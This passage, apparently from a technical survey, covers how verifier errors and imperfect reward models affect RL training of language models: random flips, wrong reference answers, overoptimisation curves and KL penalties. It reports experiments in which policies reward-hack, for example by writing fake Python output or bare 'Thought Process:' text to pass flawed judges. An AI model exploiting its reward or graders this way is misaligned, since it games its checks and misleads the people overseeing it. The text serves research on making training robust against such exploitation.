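The direction of change matches the prediction. Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind, so the claim that they eventually catch up remains untested. The runs also had no KL penalty. With one, the equation has a point where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the original policy, and a weaker reward signal leaves more wrong answers at that point. RLHF normally includes this penalty, so random scoring errors can lower the policy's final quality however long training lasts.

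The two settings with a *J* of 0.3 ended differently, possibly because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. A policy that starts out mostly wrong rarely passes a strict verifier, so σ is small and each rare pass gets more weight. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, *J*/σ is about 1.6 for the strict verifier and 0.7 for the lenient one. A false positive therefore did more harm than a false negative in this experiment, even at the same *J*.

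*J* and pairwise accuracy are related. If the verifier's errors on a correct answer and a wrong answer are independent, the chance that it passes only the correct one, minus the chance that it passes only the wrong one, is *J*. If a tie counts as half a success, pairwise accuracy *a* is (1 + *J*)/2, so the average push of 2*a* − 1 equals *J*.

Pairwise accuracy and *J* can differ when scores have no fixed pass mark, as with a learned reward model. Suppose a reward model ranks the answers to every prompt perfectly but scores all chemistry answers above all poems. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but any single pass mark would pass bad chemistry answers or fail good poems, so *J* could be close to zero. GRPO and RLOO compare only answers to the same prompt, so pairwise accuracy is the more relevant measure for a learned score. Both measures differ from the share of correct verdicts. If 90% of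 answers are wrong, a verifier that fails every answer is right 90% of the time but has a *J* of zero.

### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The policy can't learn to cause or avoid such an error, so the error rates stay the same throughout training.

Policies can tolerate many errors of this kind. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on a share of the training questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the results. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions (*J* = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where *J* is zero, it learned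 nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so the starting model also matters.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how the flips are arranged. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 others. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers with probability *p*, with a new draw each time a problem came up. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one. This factor equals 2*a* − 1 when *a* = 1 − *p*.

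The clean run scored 0.890 late in training. The noisy runs were within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, 2.0 points behind at 30%, and well behind at 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% noise is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping answers one at a time lowered scores more than flipping whole groups. Clean training reached a best score of 0.900. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were flipped, 0.864 when single answers were, and 0.854 when individual test results were. These comparisons rest on as few as two runs each. Flipping by group either keeps or reverses the order of the answers, while separate flips scramble the order within the group. Separate flips are closer to what a reward model does when it misjudges one answer.

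A small test on science questions gave a similar result. Plesner and colleagues trained the model on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice questions and tested it on 198 harder ones. It scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after training with clean rewards and 0.603 after training with 30% noise in the rewards. Each setting had only one run, so the test shows that the model can learn from noisy science rewards but gives little evidence of how much the noise lowers the score.

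A policy can improve even when its rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that GRPO's limits on the size of each update amplify habits the model already has. Another is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The cause is still disputed, but a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the reward.

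### Wrong labels that repeat

A wrong reference answer produces the same mistake every time its question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from an existing dataset that used the model's own supposedly wrong answers as references, and found that 16.4% of them were acceptable. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

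Training only on these problems left the policy below one trained on clean data by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. AIME and AMC are sets of competition problems that include questions published after the model's release. Averaged across the benchmarks, the gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

On a question with a wrong reference, the verifier fails every correct answer and passes one wrong answer. *J* is therefore negative on that question, even if it is positive across the dataset. The policy also wrote these wrong answers often, because they came from the same model. The policy's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, and its answers lost variety faster. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already makes.

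Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Across five base models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

One result is harder to explain. When the reference answers were random integers, the policy fell below its starting accuracy. A policy should rarely write the chosen integer, so nearly all its rewards should be zero, and identical rewards should produce no update.

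*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* involve different kinds of error, though their titles seem to contradict each other. In the first, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so later correct updates tended to cancel a wrong one. In the second, Zhu and Kang's errors were fixed to particular questions and matched what the model already tended to write, so they accumulated. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way. At low error rates the results are also fairly close, since 10% wrong references lowered performance by only 1.5 points.

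Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of practice, because a rule-based verifier always scores the same answer the same way. Plesner and colleagues accept that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. Fixed errors are probably more realistic, although not all of them will match the model's own mistakes as closely as the errors in Zhu and Kang's study did.

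### Errors the policy can learn to cause

A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or the answer. If the policy can write that feature, as it can a phrase, training can make it more common, which raises the error rate. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors by adding one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of sums the policy gets right in a single attempt.

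| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
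| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Randomly passing half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 3.4 points, but passing only the wrong answers that contained "python" left it unable to do the task. The policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution, and passed every time. When the word was "Certainly" instead, the policy opened with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Once almost every answer passed, the rewards within a group were identical, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

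To explain the difference, the team defined a trigger's conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, let $S_t$ be the set of sampled answers that contain it, and let *A*\* be the advantage each answer would get from a perfect verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A trigger's conditional advantage is positive if answers containing it tend to be better than average, and negative if they tend to be worse. Each of 51 training runs of OLMo3-7B used a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of answers before training and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. The policy trained with it levelled off at 68% correct. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and that policy came to repeat its instructions, with 2% correct. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage of −0.14 but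 appeared in only 5.9% of answers. It gradually disappeared during training, and the policy reached 89% correct.

A false positive does the most harm when the feature that triggers it is already common and tends to accompany bad answers. The error rate before training is a poor guide to that harm. Egashira and colleagues passed near-misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results got worse, probably because the errors now pushed the policy consistently towards overestimating or underestimating.

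The effect also depends on the starting model and on how reliably the trigger works. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault did not affect it. With the original models, a "python" fault that fired 80% of the time delayed learning but no longer destroyed it completely, and one that fired half the time had almost no effect. At that rate, a correct answer still received about twice the average reward of a wrong one containing the trigger.

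Policies can often learn to avoid false negatives. When the verifier failed every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, though later. But if the verifier fails every answer in a whole subject, all the rewards are equal, so the policy can't improve on that subject from those prompts.

Faults like these artificial ones also arise without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model acting as judge tended to pass answers that opened like reasoning. After training against that judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues also tried language models as judges of code. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter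 judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. These results are consistent with exploitation, but one run per judge isn't enough to prove it.

### Looking for a safe level of accuracy

Gupta and Joshi report that training on the verdicts of judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to measure a judge's accuracy. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer for the judge to check against a reference. Among the models Yan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-1.7B scored 81.1% and Qwen3-4B scored 92.0%, close to Gupta and Joshi's two figures.

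The lower figure doesn't fit the theory for random errors. On a balanced set, 81% accuracy means a *J* of about 0.62, which should be more than enough for learning. Either the errors were systematic or the judge was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's, and both are plausible. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 answers on which stronger judges disagreed, Qwen3-1.7B scored 51.5% and Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%. Only 29.1% of those answers are correct, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would score 70.9%.

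The cut-off could also lie anywhere between 81% and 92%, and it may differ for other tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares judges on HealthBench, a set of health questions with written grading criteria. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 when trained with a judge that was 84% accurate, and 0.42 and 0.41 with judges that were 77% and 73% accurate. The accuracies were measured on only 40 tasks, so the order of the judges is uncertain, but two of them were below the level that had done damage in the *VerifyBench* result.

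Neither result gives a threshold for a reward model. The *VerifyBench* figures measure accuracy in judging single answers against a reference, so 81% there is not equivalent to 81% pairwise accuracy without a reference.

### From verifiers to preference scores

The experiments on random flips, wrong references and trigger words all used verifiers or fixed tests on tasks where researchers could establish the right answer. Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly leaves out learned preference models. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

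The arithmetic of advantages carries over, since GRPO computes them from preference scores the same way it does from other numerical rewards. The distinction between errors the policy can cause and errors it can't also carries over, because it depends on how training reinforces answers and not on where the reward comes from. The exact role of *J* doesn't carry over, because *J* requires a pass mark, though researchers can impose one. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed 2.0% of incorrect answers and failed 39.2% of correct ones when used with a pass mark, which gives a *J* of about 0.59. That value describes the reward model and the chosen pass mark together, on that test set.

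Lv and colleagues present their random flips as a way to study noisy reward models, but the two are only partly comparable. A trained reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so its errors don't change each time that answer is scored, whereas the errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiment do. A reward model's errors can still average out if they vary unpredictably across the policy's answers, but they accumulate if they follow a feature that many of those answers share.

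Two reward models with the same low pairwise accuracy in STEM can therefore affect training differently. A model that can't detect a sign error will rank some derivations almost at random, and the policy will learn slowly. The policy can instead exploit a model that scores fluent or heavily formatted derivations higher, whether or not they are correct.

Preference scores may also be easier to exploit than pass/fail rewards. In the "Certainly" experiment, learning stopped once every answer passed. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so differences remain and the updates continue. Length is an obvious feature to exploit, since NVIDIA's English reward model often ranked a wrong answer first after it was lengthened. When Egashira and colleagues passed wrong answers of a certain length, the fault mostly delayed learning, because it was hard for the policy to hit the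 right range. Length is easier to exploit when a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, because each added paragraph can raise the score a little.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Some scoring errors make no difference to training, and a few can help. Shang and colleagues worked this out for scores of any size, not just passes and fails. In their simplest setting, each answer has a logit, the number that a softmax function converts into a probability, and training changes the logit of an answer *y* at the rate

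$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where π(*y*) is the answer's current probability, *r*(*y*) its score and *r̄* the policy's average score. An answer gains ground quickly if it has an above-average score and the policy already writes it often.

A mediocre answer can hold back a better one during training, because an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.37, about 26 times as fast. As the mediocre answer takes over, the average climbs towards 0.8, and the best answer's advantage and probability both shrink. Shang and colleagues proved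 that the best answer's rise can be delayed arbitrarily long if it starts out rare enough.

A scoring error can help training. If the reward model wrongly gives a mediocre answer a very low score, the policy skips it and moves directly to the best one, reaching a high true reward sooner than it would with a perfect reward model.

An error is benign if it has almost no effect on the outcome. If a bad answer scores below the policy's average, it loses probability whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. An error also has little influence if the policy almost never writes the answer in question. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that allow for such errors.

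The familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest score, which can draw the policy towards it. A less obvious one is giving a bad answer a middling score. Training will eventually move the policy away from that answer, but if the policy writes it often, training can stall there first, just as it does on a mediocre answer. In physics, this could happen with a fluent derivation that reaches a wrong result, if it scores above the policy's average and correct derivations are rare.

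Shang and colleagues tested the idea on instruction following. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and gave half credit for meeting one of them. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model than the other, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. In those cases, giving credit only for meeting both constraints could teach it both. In other cases half credit worked and all-or-nothing credit failed, so giving a half-right answer a low score doesn't always help.

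The proofs cover a simplified policy, a softmax over fixed features of each answer, trained on a single prompt with exact gradients. A real policy shares its weights across prompts and learns from a few samples at a time. Similarity between answers also matters, because moving towards the mediocre answer can help the policy reach the best one if the two share enough features.

The guarantee that an error on a rare answer stays benign holds for a given length of training only if the answer's starting probability is below a threshold. In the proof, that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

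## What happens as optimisation continues

The longer optimisation continues, the more it picks out answers that the reward model overrates, even when the policy keeps writing the same kinds of answers. Training also changes what the policy writes, so its answers become less like those in the reward model's training pairs.

### Selection favours overestimates

Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*, and both average zero. A high score then usually reflects some of each, because a lucky error raises the score just as quality does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with score *s* when *X* and *Z* follow normal distributions:

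$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

A fixed share *q* of each extra point of score is real improvement, and the rest is error. If the variables are normally distributed, pairwise accuracy on random pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(√*q*)/π, so *q* is 0.79 for a reward model with 85% accuracy and 0.21 for one with 65%.

In best-of-16 sampling, the less accurate reward model gives its winning answer a higher score, even though that answer is worse. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the winner under the 85% model scores about 2.0 above average and is actually 1.6 better. Under the 65% model, the winner scores 3.9 above average but is only 0.8 better. Training on comparisons tends to shrink scores that the data don't support, which would reduce the overestimate, but the 65% model's winner would still be only 0.8 better than average.

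In this simple model, the winner's expected quality always rises with its score, so extra optimisation is inefficient but never harmful. Gao and colleagues observed declines in quality, so independent normal errors can't fully explain their results.

### Answers unlike the training pairs

Quality can fall when a pattern in the training pairs doesn't hold outside them. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers. Past some length, the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving.

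More comparisons of the same kind may not fix this. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly learns the closest fit to its training answers, much as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the best fit to the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit to a later policy's answers, even with unlimited data. The gradients estimated from the reward model's scores are then inaccurate too, and training may never reach the best available policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces the problem to answers that are rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score.

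Both the prompts and the answers can differ from those the reward model was trained on. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits this mismatch into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that comes from the policy. A reward model trained mostly on general chat and then used on physics has a prompt mismatch before the first update, and the policy's drift adds to the mismatch as training goes on.

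The reward doesn't always become less reliable as the policy drifts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, then compared the judge's rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. But the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Those groups left almost nothing to learn from, which probably limited how far the policy moved.

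### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on longer optimisation. Measuring true quality throughout a run would require many human judgements, so they used a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores stand in for those judgements. It had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

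The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team plotted it against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's score to zero. Each method has its own curve:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient from the training objective. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

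| Method | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

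The gold score peaked higher with larger proxy reward models. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was the same for every proxy size and only β fell as the proxies grew, so a better proxy mainly weakened the effect that eventually lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues link the shortfall in α to the selection of noise, and β mostly to answers outside the proxy's training range. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

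The same *d* represents different amounts of optimisation in best-of-*n* and PPO. In best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples. In PPO without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the policy needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score.

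The experiment doesn't measure differences between the gold model's scores and what people would prefer, because it treats those scores as the definition of good. Each curve also averages over a broad range of instructions, which could hide domains that peak at different points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when policies trained on written grading criteria, rather than a preference model, face prompts outside their training distribution.

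### Two domains with different peaks

An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose two domains follow the best-of-*n* curve with α = 1, and β is 0.1 in the domain where the reward model is better and 0.2 in the other. The domains have equal weight, and the policy moves the same distance in each.

| Distance *d* | Gain, stronger domain | Gain, weaker domain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
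| 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 3.3 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 4.0 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 1.25 |

The average peaks near *d* = 3.3, but the weaker domain peaks at 2.5, so a developer who stops at the best average has already let the weaker domain decline. At *d* = 4, the average is still higher than it was at 2.5, although the weaker domain has lost more than a third of its gain. By *d* = 5, the stronger domain has reached its peak and the weaker domain has lost all of its gain.

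With these coefficients, best-of-*n* would need about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach *d* = 2.5 and about 180,000 to reach 3.3, so few developers would get past the peak with this method. Reinforcement learning can reach much higher values of *d*, and the position of its peak is more sensitive to β. With α = 1, its curve peaks at *d* = 2.7 if β is 0.5 and at about 20 if β is 0.25. A modest difference between reward models could therefore put the peaks of two domains far apart.

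### How much optimisation the data can support

A developer might expect the smallest subset of the preference data to have the earliest peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons *M* and the divergence budget *K*. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting policy, Δ, then satisfies

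$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The *K* part holds because a small divergence limits how strongly the policy can favour any set of answers. The *M* part holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the best of *m* normal draws is only about σ√(2 log *m*) above average. The team also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit when there are enough comparisons, including with noisy labels.

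The achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of the divergence budget *K* or of roughly log *M*, whichever is smaller. Raising *K* far beyond log(*pM*) can't increase the gain. The bound levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured comes from a reward model that makes worse use of them.

To test the dependence on *M*, Aouad and colleagues used NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 chatbot prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score it could reach at any level of optimisation.

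For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Across all proxy sizes, √(log *M*) explained 97 to 99% with clean labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. Its advantage over log *M* is less clear. For the smallest proxy, log *M* explained 99.0% with clean labels and slightly more than √(log *M*) with noisy ones.

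The experiment increased *M* by raising the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. It also used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal KL-penalised policy, so it didn't test the law on policies whose weights had changed.

For HelpSteer3-Preference's 4,918 STEM pairs and 18,638 General pairs, the limit for General is only about 7% higher if *p* = 1 and σ is the same for both. With *p* = 0.01, the difference is 13%. The formula therefore predicts only a small gap from the number of pairs alone. However, the theorem describes a single pool of answers with independent rewards, not separate domains. A real reward model can use General pairs to judge STEM answers, and can apply a rule learned from one derivation to another. In practice, the formula also applies only above a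 minimum number of comparisons, since Gao and colleagues found that their reward models learned very little from fewer than about 2,000.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still lead to bad answers when a policy is optimised hard enough against it. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except for one kind of bad answer, which always gets the top score and which the starting policy writes once in 10,000 attempts. These answers appear in only 0.02% of random pairs of the policy's answers, so they would barely affect a benchmark score. But best-of-10 sampling would return one of them on 0.1% of prompts, best-of-1,000 on about 10%, and best-of-10,000 on 63%.

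Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this. They measure the reward model's error ε as the square root of its average squared error on the starting policy's answers. The coverage coefficient *C* is larger when the starting policy rarely writes the kind of answer the developer wants. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the quality lost relative to a good policy is at most about

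$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

where *N* is the number of samples, the same quantity as *n* above. The left-hand term shrinks because more samples make it likelier that the batch contains a good answer. The right-hand term grows because more samples also turn up rare answers with large errors. Huang and colleagues proved that this growth is real in some cases, and not just a weakness of the bound.

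The two terms balance when *N* is around (*C*/ε)^(2/3). Doubling the reward model's error lowers that number by 37%, while making good answers eight times rarer raises it fourfold. A difficult physics question can require more samples to find a sound derivation and also make the reward model less able to recognise one. Huang and colleagues note that developers may have no way of knowing, for a given prompt, where more sampling starts to hurt.

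In their experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the reward model. With 8,192 samples per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while a 7-billion-parameter one raised it by 13.1%. On the harder MATH problems, the smaller reward model raised accuracy by 3.3%, which was within the margin of error, and the larger one raised it by 21.7%.

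The same problem arises when the reward model comes from human comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model converges to the true parameters as data accumulate, with error measured in a way that depends on what the comparisons cover. But the policy that maximises the fitted reward can still fail. If few comparisons involve a feature, the estimate of its value can be badly wrong with little effect on the overall fit, and the policy may choose answers because of that feature. Maximising a pessimistic estimate, which lowers uncertain scores, gives a near-optimal policy as long as the data cover good answers.

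*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that the outcome depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best answers, not on its average error. Huang and colleagues' formula still gives a bound on the damage based on average error, but the bound becomes too loose to be useful as optimisation gets stronger.

### When a KL penalty offers no protection

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the starting policy, yet be no better than it.

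This is possible because a policy can reach extreme scores with little KL divergence. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail. A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 points by writing answers that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which takes about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. It can gain as much by writing answers that score above a million once in 100,000 attempts, which takes only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of scoring above *t* is e^(−*t*), either change takes about 10 nats. The penalty then works as intended, because the same gain requires about the same divergence however extreme the scores are.

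Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the ideal policy's true quality rise without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality, even when they average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is noisy on ordinary answers and exact on very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to ordinary answers that the model happens to overrate, so stricter selection by score stops yielding better answers.

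The open reward models that the team tested appeared light-tailed. The team used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also used an automated search to find token sequences with unusually high scores. Writing the best of these 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search found no way to raise the score substantially with little KL divergence, though a stronger search might.

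Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from errors that depend on the answer's quality. For example, a feature that raises the score may also make the answer worse. A policy that can produce such a feature can exploit the error even if the tails are light.

### What a penalty, early stopping and new data change

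In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't change the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. Penalised runs settled at a shorter distance, much as if they had been stopped early. At the same distance, their proxy scores were higher than those of unpenalised runs, so the proxy score overstated their quality. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

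Early stopping has the same effect more directly, but the developer has to know when quality peaks. They can't tell from the proxy score, which keeps rising after quality starts to fall. In best-of-*n* sampling, limiting *n* has the same effect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much optimisation must reduce quality, and introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the best setting.

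Another approach is to change how the system uses the scores. Huang and colleagues' method replaces the exponential factor in the ideal KL-penalised policy with one that grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold, so a single mistaken score gets less weight. Its guaranteed minimum quality holds however many samples the developer draws. On GSM8K with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the method changed the 5.6% loss to a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary best-of-*n* did about as well.

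The right choice also depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* shows that if the developer chooses *n* well, ordinary best-of-*n* is optimal for win rate, the chance of beating a competing answer. Huang and colleagues' method can fall short on that measure. The paper proposes a different regularised version that is optimal for win rate and doesn't get worse as *n* grows.

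New preference data can improve the curve itself. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repeatedly retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers, as DeepSeek later did, by assuming that α and β stay the same and that the policy covers an equal part of the distance *d* in each of *k* rounds:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra gain is β*d* log *k*. It is largest where β is large, so a domain with a weak reward model should benefit most from retraining. Each further round adds to the gain, but by less than the one before. Retraining doesn't change α, so in this formula it doesn't reduce the selection of noise.

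In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained proxy reward models over four rounds. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

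Reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far did better than those trained on only the newest round or on a fixed-size sample. New data extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, but in every round the proxy's distribution of scores moved away from the gold model's again at high divergence.

The starting point for each round also mattered. It was safest to return to the original policy each time and train it against the improved reward model. When the team continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its answers had become less varied. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran each round long enough for the policy to pass the peak, after which a better reward model couldn't easily undo the damage. New data therefore help most if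 they arrive before the decline, or if the developer discards the damaged policy.

### One limit for several domains

In the invented two-domain example, the best shared limit gives an average gain of 1.67, compared with 1.88 if each domain stopped at its own peak. At the shared limit, the stronger domain is still 0.28 short of its peak, and the weaker one has already fallen 0.14 below its own. A stricter limit helps the weaker domain at the expense of the stronger one, and a looser limit does the opposite.

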